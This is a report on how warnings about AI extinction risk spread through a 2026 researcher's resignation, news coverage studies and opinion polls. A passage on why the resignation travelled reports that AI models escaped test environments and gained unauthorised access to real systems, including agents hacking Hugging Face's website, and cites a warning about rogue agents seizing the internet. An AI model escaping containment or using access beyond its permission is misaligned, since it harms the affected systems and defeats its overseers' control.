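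Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, objected that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on too many things that nobody can now foresee. It considered itself qualified to judge only their chapter on history, which uses Chernobyl and the Titanic to show that people struggle to believe in a disaster even after it has begun. Those examples are a good answer to someone who dismisses the danger because experts sound calm, but they can't show that the danger from AI is real, since people have also predicted many disasters that never happened.

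A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The pause letter had proposed a halt of a set length, but this ban might never end because experts disagree so widely. It would still let companies train any system short of superintelligence.

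Over 800 people signed at the launch, and the count later passed 100,000. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again. More surprising signatories included Steve Bannon, formerly President Trump's strategist; Susan Rice, formerly President Obama's national security adviser; and Prince Harry.

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened at the Sundance festival in January 2026 and in American cinemas that March. Daniel Roher, who had won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed it with Charlie Tyrell. Roher was about to become a father, and he put his worries about his child's future to people who expect catastrophe, people who expect abundance, and the heads of the leading AI companies. Yudkowsky, Altman and Amodei are among those interviewed. Roher ends up somewhere between the optimists and the pessimists, as "apocaloptimist" suggests, so the film is a much less direct appeal than the book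 or the statement.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned that day. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a series of seven posts, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

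In the rest of the thread, Coxon wrote that he expected AI systems soon to be able to hack anything and to acquire real power. He said "the people building AI" sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is out, and that executives who sound measured in the press had privately told him they were afraid. As quoted by paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, he explained that they carry on because Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but trust nobody else to act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first. He thought a private company should not make that decision alone, and suggested that the remedy might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake.

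According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the thread began. In it, Coxon said that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 and that colleagues had begun to talk about "crunch time" and the "endgame" (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). But he was optimistic that American laboratories could agree to slow down.

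The next day Coxon told Axios that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported from that interview that he had given up his equity to leave. That evening he told CNN's Anderson Cooper that he was not scared of today's models but of AI being used to make itself more intelligent. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough* (2026) reports that he also told CBS that AI development didn't look so different from *Terminator*.

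The first message had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts by 13 September. An Associated Press report, published by Fortune as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), said that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts repeat views by the same person, so the number of people was certainly lower than the number of views. The message in the same thread about AI killing everyone had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it on 10 September, less than a quarter of the opening message's total. Most people who saw the resignation on X therefore did not see Coxon's claim about extinction there, although many will have seen it in the news.

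### Agreement from colleagues

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, adding that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Zeteo recorded 40.2 million views for this reply, many more than for the message it answered.

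Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, two more safety researchers at Anthropic, also backed the account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said that many of her peers felt the same. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that preventing such an outcome had been his job. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more cautious. He had no probability estimate for literal extinction, but he found the current pace terrifying.

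Outside the companies, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10 percent was a reasonable estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term.

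These replies confirm that Coxon described a fairly common view among people who work on safety at the laboratories. They are weaker evidence that the view is common among "the people building AI", his broader phrase, because staff who disagreed had little reason to contradict a departing colleague in front of millions. The percentages are personal guesses, as Stanciuc stresses about Hubinger's.

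### What the company leaders said

Amodei had also been issuing warnings all year. In January he published an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared lawmakers to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree so slow that he takes a day to say hello.

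Anthropic first responded to Coxon with a standard statement about the strength of its safeguards. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he warned that large groups of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet within six months, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* (2026). He called the speed of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). On CNN the next day, he said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

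Altman replied to the essay that he also thought the industry needed to pace itself, and that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. In *Pacing the frontier*, Reece (2026), a software developer who generally favours OpenAI, thought this was significant because the two men rarely agree. Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns (Garfinkle, 2026, *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*).

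The leaders agreed with Coxon about the danger more than about the remedy. He had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic did give six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, employee-like access in October, so paddo is too harsh in concluding that Amodei's agreement required no sacrifice and changed nothing. Signs of a slowdown are harder to find. In November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. A comparison with the previous year can't show whether the pace changed after September, but it doesn't support the idea that the company had already slowed down.

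### The sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the pause letter, gave the most careful sceptical reply. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected the idea that AI might wipe out humanity within five years, and argued that a constant focus on such scenarios had made AI's existing harms worse. But he valued the thread as testimony about what people at the two companies think, and complained that the media rarely separate what Coxon had seen from his speculation. That distinction is useful because Coxon could report private conversations first-hand, but his work in pretraining gave him no special knowledge of how likely extinction is.

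Marcus also defended Coxon against false claims about his career. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, had expressed surprise at so definite a conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had worked at Anthropic for a matter of months at most, and he left before any of his equity there had vested. But he had previously spent more than two years at OpenAI, and his thread was about both companies.

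Others attacked the claim itself. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called it "absolutely preposterous". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, tried to break it down by treating risk as the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that thing is. He argued that every future human life is an enormous exposure, but that "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard and more ordinary losses are far likelier. He is right that Coxon's thread did not describe a mechanism step by step. Benthall also mocked the title phrase, which he took from Marks, by asking what could be as bad as extinction. A standard answer is a permanent loss of control over humanity's future.

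Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that Coxon never told people what they were supposed to do. Coxon had suggested a ban and urged his former colleagues to demand different conditions, but people watching at home could do neither. Viewers of Hawking's 2014 BBC interview had been in a similar position. Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, dismissed the whole story as one imposed by the AI industry. Coxon had anticipated this charge, writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

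### Why this resignation travelled further

Coxon's opening message had about 28 times as many views as Leike's and well over 100 times as many as Sharma's, although Leike had been far more senior. Lichtenberg considers Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's and doubts that the argument explains the difference. The wording may still have mattered, since Leike complained about a company's priorities and Sharma about the state of the world, while Coxon said in one plain sentence that two named companies were gambling with the reader's life.

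The biggest change since Sharma's resignation in February was in the news. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI's agents had hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Garfinkle reports the theory that this gave people a concrete example of AI going rogue, at a time when many already worried about jobs and data centres. The order of events fits this theory, because a warning about loss of control is easier to believe a few weeks after a small loss of control. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, noted that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI also announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This made talk of superhuman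 systems sound less far-fetched.

paddo credits the replies instead, arguing that Hubinger and the others turned one man's claim into a disclosure. The speed and huge audience of Hubinger's reply support this, but he was answering a post that was already spreading, so some of his audience came from Coxon. The willingness of staff to speak up also had earlier causes. The July letter had shown more than a thousand of them that their colleagues shared their concern, and Deutscher reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had spoken out two days before Coxon did.

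The planned publicity probably helped, with an exclusive in a national newspaper and television interviews within a day. It can't be the main reason, because Hinton had the New York Times and a much bigger name in 2023. After the first day, reactions from public figures also kept the story going. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, and lawmakers from both American parties responded within two days. With a single case and so many things happening at once, nobody can tell how much each cause contributed. The summer's incidents are the most likely to have made the difference, since they would explain why the public was ready to listen and why so many insiders were ready to agree.

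## What news coverage did with the warnings

Coxon's warning spread on X, but most people who heard about the pause letter or Hinton's departure probably heard from news outlets. Critics often complain that journalists gave extinction far too much space. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* stated in 2023 that dystopian depictions of AI had "far outweighed the utopian ones". The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that journalists emphasize possible future extinction and divert attention from discrimination, inequality and environmental damage. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, accepts that some journalists do this, but argues that AI coverage overall follows the industry's lead and is mostly positive. The available counts support Nielsen on how much space extinction gets, but support him less clearly on tone.

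### How often existential risk appeared

The largest count comes from a 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI that 168 news outlets published online between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify 16,312 that reported at least one harm. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the harms into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

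Existential risk ranked fifth among six categories of harm, appearing in 7.24 percent of the articles that reported harms. Half of the articles that reported harms covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal matters such as privacy and discrimination. Only environmental harm was rarer, at 1.9 percent. Existential risk appeared in just under 3 percent of all the AI articles in the sample. Extinction alone must have been rarer, because the category also included misalignment and loss of control leading to war.

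The researchers could not retrieve about three-quarters of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls, and they dropped six other categories that GPT-4o classified badly. Neither problem could plausibly turn 7 percent into a majority. But counting articles gives a front-page interview with Hinton the same weight as a passing mention of the Terminator, so existential risk may have made more of an impression on readers than its share of articles suggests.

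### Coverage before ChatGPT

Journalists were writing about loss of control well before Hawking's op-ed. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) covers more than 8,000 paragraphs about AI or robots from 30 years of the New York Times, starting in 1986. Three paid online workers labelled each paragraph for optimism and for particular hopes and fears. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period. AI coverage was lowest in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009.

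The share of AI articles that mentioned a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. That trend is based on only 231 mentions in the whole period, and a mention was counted even if only one worker had labeled it as such. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on mentions of military AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

One of the mentions came from a 2009 front-page article about computer scientists who had met at Asilomar in California and were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Researchers had thus raised this danger in a leading newspaper five years before Hawking did. AI coverage rose sharply after the article, but also after technical advances in deep learning, and Fast and Horvitz do not determine the cause.

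By 2021, elite American newspapers rarely mentioned existential risk from AI. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Three graduate students coded the articles by hand and found that benefits dominated in 46 percent and drawbacks in 37 percent. More than half mentioned AI's technical shortcomings, but only a few mentioned an existential threat to humanity. Writers rarely used the word "superintelligence", and those who did were usually criticising hype.

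Russell gave his Reith Lectures in the middle of that year, though on British radio. He and Hawking may have helped make the idea of AI risk respectable, but these newspapers did not include it in their everyday reporting on AI.

### The year around ChatGPT's release

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after. They found 5,846 articles on 18 popular free news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the Times of India. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842.

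Software labelled each sentence about AI by the kinds of situation it described, such as someone giving a warning or something being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and the label for warnings became three times as common. Two people also classified 400 of the danger-related sentences by hand, and the share they judged to present AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two-thirds.

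Ryazanov and colleagues attribute this change first to worries about fraud and abuse, such as convincing scam emails and cheating in exams, and then to threats that writers left vague. Extinction does not explain most of it. Vague threats roughly doubled, to nearly 30 percent of the danger-related sentences. Some may reflect the pause letter or Hinton's interviews rather than the chatbot itself, since the sample runs to the end of May 2023.

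Headlines from the same twelve months were less uniform. For *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), Sanguinetti and Palomo collected 1,682 of them from one national and one regional newspaper in each of the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. They scored each headline for "AI anxiety" using nine features. Some features cover how the headline portrays AI, such as whether it performs a human action or threatens to escape control. Others cover style, such as pronouns, the future tense and ease of reading, so a high score can mean clickbait as well as fear.

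The average score rose by 10.59 percent after ChatGPT's release. It fell by 6.82 percent in the national papers and rose by 61.41 percent in the regional ones. The regional figure probably overstates the change, because scores at four of the five regional papers rose by only 16 to 59 percent. La Voz de Galicia, the calmest of the ten papers, supplied most of the regional headlines before the release but only about a third afterwards, which would have raised the regional average even if no paper had changed its style.

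Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones before and after the release, although the negative share grew. In both groups of newspapers, the anxiety score began to fall in March 2023. If the pause letter at the end of that month and Hinton's interviews in May had made AI headlines more anxious in general, the score should have risen.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit looked for recurring ideas in coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that journalists often treated AI as unavoidable while leaving open where it would lead. Comparisons with nuclear weapons or climate change were common in all three papers. The extinction statement also compared AI with nuclear war, but the similarity doesn't show who borrowed from whom. Magalhães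 thinks journalists served the interests of big technology companies by making AI seem inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist it.

American coverage of AI is gloomy partly because American news in general is gloomy. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, had two language models state the moral of 8,924 AI articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were the most likely to have a cautionary moral. But the researchers estimated that 33 percent of North American AI articles were negative, compared with 41 percent of North American articles on other subjects. Once they allowed for negative tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. The remaining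 gap could reflect researchers' warnings, or the lawsuits and job fears that American reporters were covering.

### Coverage of the letters and resignations

The closest thing to a measurement of how the press handled the 2023 warnings is a master's dissertation, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025). Horváthová searched British newspapers for articles about existential risk from AI published in the six months after ChatGPT's release and found 423, of which 196, from 33 newspapers, were relevant. Weekly numbers peaked in May 2023, the month of Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. ChatGPT had been out for five months by then, so the timing suggests that the warnings themselves drove much of this coverage. Governments probably contributed too, because the White House and the British prime minister both met with AI executives that month.

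Most of the 196 articles mentioned existential risk only in passing. Horváthová read five closely and found that they tended to quote an influential person on the danger before moving on to topics such as regulation, competition with China or Scottish industry. They spent little space on how a catastrophe might happen. A reader could learn from such an article that Hinton and Altman were worried without learning why, which would make the warning hard to evaluate.

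Horváthová says she opposes the focus on distant, apocalyptic futures, so her counts are more trustworthy than her interpretations. The counts are also somewhat high because she included articles about autonomous weapons.

No study found for this report compares coverage just before and just after a particular letter, interview or resignation, and none covers news from 2025 or 2026. Vicsek and colleagues published in 2026 with a sample that ends in 2022, and Piper and Pearman published the same year with one that ends in 2024. Nobody seems to have counted the coverage of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the superintelligence statement or Coxon's resignation, so existential risk may now take up a much larger share of the news than it did in the 27-country study.

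### Left- and right-leaning outlets

In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of right-leaning outlets' articles about harms and 6.8 percent of left-leaning outlets' articles about harms. Environmental harm appeared in 0.7 percent on the right and 2.4 percent on the left. The researchers took the political labels from Media Bias Fact Check, a website that rates news sources.

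In a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 12,385 articles about AI's harms from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, again covering January 2022 to October 2024. They used GPT-4o to sort the harms into seven categories, and compared outlets by political leaning only for the 7,893 American articles.

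Allaham and colleagues grouped existential risk with other concerns in one of their seven categories, AI safety, failures and limitations, which a fifth of the American articles mentioned. In this category, left-leaning outlets mostly reported that AI was unreliable, for example that ChatGPT's guardrails were crude and easy to break. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that might cause mass harm, extinction or a loss of control over civilisation. The researchers illustrate this contrast with examples but do not count how often each kind of coverage appeared.

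Even so, right-leaning outlets covered malicious use more often than extinction. Malicious use appeared in 43 percent of their articles about harms, and discrimination or toxic content appeared in 36 percent. Their concern in the second group was often that the government would make AI "woke", or that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets covered discrimination less often, at 25 percent, and were more likely to report on algorithms that had refused people of colour mortgages or wrongly identified them as suspects. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 37 percent of their articles, compared with 26 percent of those in right-leaning outlets.

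Only about 6 percent of the American articles came from right-leaning outlets. The two studies also draw on the same news database, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The difference in how often existential risk appeared, about two percentage points, is too small for the two audiences to have seen very different amounts of it. The difference in what "AI safety" meant could matter more, because the phrase might make a reader on the left think of a faulty chatbot and a reader on the right think of the end of the world. These differences in coverage don't show whether party supporters came to hold different opinions.

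### Whom journalists quoted

Executives already had an advantage over academics in news coverage of AI. Nielsen describes a 2018 study of British news in which nearly 60 percent of AI articles concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry supplied 33 percent of the sources, almost twice as many as universities. Horváthová notes that Musk alone appeared in 12 percent of the articles.

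Ryazanov and colleagues cite an analysis of three decades of American and British news in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the media space. This concentration helps explain how a concern that few researchers call their main one could still sound like the view of the whole field. In 2023, reporters who wanted a famous AI scientist had few to choose from, and Hinton and Bengio were among the most obvious names.

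In the two years before ChatGPT, interpretations of AI in newspapers came mostly from journalists. For *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) had eleven coders record who offered each interpretation of AI in 1,588 articles, published between November 2020 and November 2022 in eight American, British, German and Swiss newspapers. Journalists offered 62.6 percent of the interpretations, business figures 13.4 percent and politicians 3.2 percent. Scientists offered 11.5 percent and tended to speak in AI's favour.

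The tone of an article varies with the people it quotes. In the sample of elite American newspapers, benefits dominated in 71 percent of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, compared with 12 percent of those that quoted only people without a stake, or nobody. Costs dominated in 56 percent of the 32 articles that quoted former employees of technology companies, such as Gebru, whom Google had fired. Quoting a critical former employee may make an article more critical, but a reporter who already plans a critical article is also likely to call one.

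After ChatGPT's release, sentences about AI more often included words for making statements and for holding positions of power. Ryazanov and colleagues take this to mean that experts and leaders became more prominent. In the British articles on existential risk that Horváthová read closely, Altman, Musk and Hinton came up often, and most articles presented academics and technology executives as one group of experts. None of these studies separately counts the researchers and executives whom journalists quoted about extinction.

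### Why the studies disagree

A study's search terms and choice of outlets affect what it can show. Horváthová searched for existential risk, so she could measure when it appeared but not its share of AI news. Zai and colleagues left out the abbreviation "AI" because it also matched authors' initials, and so missed any article that never spelled the term out. Piper and Pearman included the abbreviation, which brought in stories about Air India, and they kept fewer than one in five of the 48,201 articles they found. Ryazanov and colleagues excluded subscription newspapers, whereas Vicsek and colleagues studied three of the best-known ones.

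Articles and headlines can also show different trends. The Guardian was in both studies of the year around ChatGPT's release, and its anxiety score fell by 6 percent while danger-related language rose across the 18 news sites. Both results can be correct. A headline has room for one idea, so counting headlines misses most passing mentions, such as a reference to human extinction near the end of an article about exam cheating. Counting every article with a mention makes a rare topic look more common.

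An article can mention danger and still be positive about AI. A favorable article about software that catches fraudsters, for example, uses many words for danger, so 45 percent of articles could contain danger-related language while most AI coverage remains positive.

Human coders and software can classify the same text differently. Zai and colleagues analysed their newspaper articles both by hand and with automated methods. When an article discussed AI as a form of progress, the human coders mostly classified the views in it as favourable, while the software mostly classified them as unfavourable. Politicians were the most common speakers in the automated analysis, at 32.8 percent, compared with 3.2 percent in the manual analysis, because the software counted politicians who were the subject of a sentence even if they offered no opinion on AI.

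GPT-4o handles context better, but its accuracy still depends on the categories it is given. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with human coders, it scored 0.90 with the seven categories of the six-country study and only 0.60 with the larger set in the 27-country study. Even at 0.60, the gap between societal risks at 51 percent and existential risk at 7 percent is large enough to trust. Existential risk's fifth place is less certain, because harmful content such as child abuse material came fourth with only 8.3 percent.

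## Public concern about AI in polls over time

Existential risk took up a small share of AI news in 2023, yet many Americans said they were worried about it. On 3 April 2023, a few days after the pause letter made headlines, the pollster YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Forty-six percent were concerned, 19 percent very and 27 percent somewhat (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023).

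YouGov has since repeated the question in the same words. The share fell for a year and a half, then recovered in 2025. If researchers' warnings had steadily persuaded people, it should have grown as more researchers spoke out.

### The same question since 2023

The later figures in the table come from YouGov for November 2023, YouGov (2024) for March 2024, MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* for the end of 2024, and YouGov (2025) for both polls in 2025. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story with two versions, one of which ends with AI killing everyone.

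| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned | Main warnings since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | Pause letter |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | Hinton's departure from Google, extinction statement |
| March 2024 | 39% | None as prominent |
| November to December 2024 | 36% | Leike's resignation, *A Right to Warn* |
| March 2025 | 37% | *The Problem* |
| June 2025 | 43% | *AI 2027* |

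Concern was highest just after the pause letter. It slipped during the months of Hinton's interviews and the extinction statement, and kept falling in 2024, when Leike resigned and laboratory staff published their letter. It rose again in 2025, before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared that autumn.

*AI 2027* could have contributed to the recovery, but other worries grew by about as much. YouGov found that between March and June 2025, the share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 percent. The share very concerned about a loss of face-to-face contact rose from 41 to 46 percent, and distrust of AI's accuracy rose from 43 to 50 percent. A story about extinction has no obvious bearing on face-to-face contact, so a general souring on AI is the likelier explanation. Fear for jobs doesn't seem to have driven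 it, since the share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48 percent in August 2024 to 31 percent in June 2025.

In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned. Unless moderates were much less worried than conservatives, the national figure was probably above 46 percent, the previous high in the series. By then the book, the superintelligence statement and a documentary had appeared, and AI agents had broken out of test environments at two companies. The series has no reading for this question between June 2025 and September 2026, so it can't separate the effects of these events.

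### How large a change has to be

Most of YouGov's later polls had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, meaning that about 95 percent of samples drawn the same way would give results within 4 points of the true figure.

The difference between two polls is less precise than either poll alone, because each has its own error. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 2.04² + 2.04², or about 2.9 points. The rise from 37 to 43 percent in 2025 is 2.1 standard errors, only just above the 1.96 that statisticians conventionally use as the threshold for more than chance. Its 95 percent range runs from about 0.3 to 11.7 points, so concern may have barely changed or may have risen sharply. Rounding could also affect the result, because a reported gap of 6 points could be anything from 5 to 7 points in the samples, or 1.7 to 2.4 standard errors.

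The fall from 46 percent in April 2023 to 36 percent in late 2024 is much better supported. The April poll was almost 20 times the usual size, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points, and the fall is nearly five times that. Even if both polls had been of ordinary size, the fall would be about 3.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries. The fall is the best-supported change in the whole series up to 2025, and it happened while some of the world's most famous AI researchers were warning of extinction.

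These calculations account only for chance differences in who was sampled. YouGov's respondents have chosen to join its panel, and people who never would may think differently. The first poll covered all adults, while some of the later ones covered only citizens. That difference can't explain the decline, because a second poll, conducted only among citizens on 7 to 11 April 2023, also found 46 percent concerned.

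Answers to YouGov's question about AI's effects on society moved in a similar way, and by more. The share of Americans who expected negative effects fell from 42 percent in March 2024 to 34 percent in December 2024, then rose 13 points, or about 4.5 standard errors, to 47 percent by June 2025. YouGov (2026) found 46 percent in a poll that ended on 2 April 2026, so the book and the superintelligence statement had no visible effect on the answers.

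The words people choose to describe their feelings about AI have changed even less. In March 2024, 54 percent picked "cautious" from a list, 49 percent "concerned" and 22 percent "scared". Two years later, although AI systems had changed enormously, the figures were 54, 47 and 23 percent.

### Concern before the pause letter

YouGov did not ask its extinction question before the pause letter, so its polls can't show whether the letter raised concern to 46 percent or concern was already that high. Monmouth University's polls suggest that much of the concern predated the letter. In 2015 Monmouth asked Americans how worried they were that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 44 percent were very or somewhat worried. When it asked again in January 2023, two months before the letter, the share had risen to 55 percent.

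The eight years between those two polls included Hawking's later interviews, Russell's lectures, a good deal of science fiction and the first two months of ChatGPT, so nobody can say what caused the 11-point rise. But Monmouth found majority concern before Hinton, Bengio or the Center for AI Safety issued any of their well-known 2023 warnings.

Public awareness of AI grew more steadily than concern did, and it kept rising through 2024 while fewer people worried that AI would end the human race. In surveys by the Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26 percent in December 2022 to 33 percent in August 2023, 40 percent in August 2024 and 47 percent in June 2025. The share rose 7 points in the first interval, which included the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement, and 7 points in each of the next two, which were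 a little longer. In February 2026, after Pew changed the wording, it was 48 percent.

General unease did jump in 2023. The Center also asks whether people feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, and stayed near that level for the next two years. This is the largest rise in concern in any of the American series. Its timing fits both the warnings and ChatGPT equally well as causes. Tens of millions of people tried the chatbot in those eight months, and the question is about daily life, which the pause letter and the extinction statement hardly discussed.

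Fear of AI as a threat to survival has risen most clearly in Britain, where YouGov asks people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or artificial intelligence was 5 percent in 2016 and 7 percent in February 2022. Fifteen months later, soon after the extinction statement, YouGov (2023) found that it had risen to 17 percent, and no other cause on the list had gained over that period. Support for government contingency plans against threats from AI rose by 20 points over the previous year, to 64 percent.

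The same Britons were no more likely than the year before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime, at 9 to 11 percent, so apparently only the catastrophe they would name had changed. AI remained well behind nuclear war at 55 percent, climate change at 38 percent and pandemics at 29 percent. Americans gave much the same answers when YouGov (2025) asked them the question in August 2025, with 16 percent naming AI and 55 percent naming nuclear war.

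YouGov asked another set of questions in Britain in May 2023 and again around the start of November, during the British government's AI Safety Summit. The share whose first thought about AI was the risk to humanity's survival was 17 percent in the first poll and 18 percent in the second, and YouGov reported that answers to every question in the survey had held constant. The extinction statement came out on 30 May, and ministers and newspapers discussed it for months. If it had alarmed many people who were not already alarmed, some of these answers should have changed. Whatever raised AI from 7 to 17 percent had probably had most of its effect by the end of May.

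### What people mean by "concerned"

Rethink Priorities, a research group, noted that people could tell YouGov they were concerned about extinction because they thought it likely, because it would be terrible, or because they worried about it a lot. In April 2023 the group ran its own poll, which asked about likelihood and worry separately. It recruited 2,444 Americans through Prolific, an online pool of survey-takers, and adjusted the results to reflect the US population.

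Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated that 9 percent of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50 years. In a YouGov poll conducted in the same month, 44 percent called AI-caused extinction very or somewhat likely, but the question set no time limit, so some respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future. In Rethink Priorities' sample, 72 percent said they worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. Only 4 percent picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42 percent who picked nuclear war.

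In YouGov's first April poll, the extinction question came straight after one that quoted the pause letter's phrase about "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened respondents. For the second poll, YouGov moved the extinction question ahead of any mention of a pause, let people answer that AI could not possibly end the human race, and asked about eight other threats. Ten percent said it was impossible, but 46 percent were again concerned, so the earlier result did not depend on the quotation.

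AI came fifth of the nine threats in the poll, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 percent each), pandemics (53 percent) and climate change (52 percent). A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, which suggests that a fair number of people will express concern about almost any disaster a pollster mentions. Only 43 percent were concerned about the end of the human race in general, slightly fewer than were concerned about AI causing it, though the first possibility includes the second. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific event more likely than a broader one that contains it.

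The second poll also tested the wording of a question on a six-month pause in some AI development. YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three versions:

- A bare question with no arguments drew 57 percent support and 22 percent opposition.
- A version that mentioned the letter, its thousand signatories and their fears drew 61 percent support and 19 percent opposition.
- A version that added the critics' case drew 60 percent support and 20 percent opposition.

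YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. Its results support that conclusion for large effects, but only about 330 people saw each version, so gaps smaller than 7 or 8 points could not be distinguished from chance. Rethink Priorities asked a question that mentioned technology leaders on both sides and found 51 percent support and 25 percent opposition.

Support differed more between two polls that used the same wording. On 3 April, 69 percent supported a pause when the question mentioned the signatories and their fears. About a week later, 61 percent did, a drop of roughly three standard errors. YouGov notes that it took the first poll shortly after the letter's release, so support may have begun to fade within days. The change in the preceding questions could also explain the drop.

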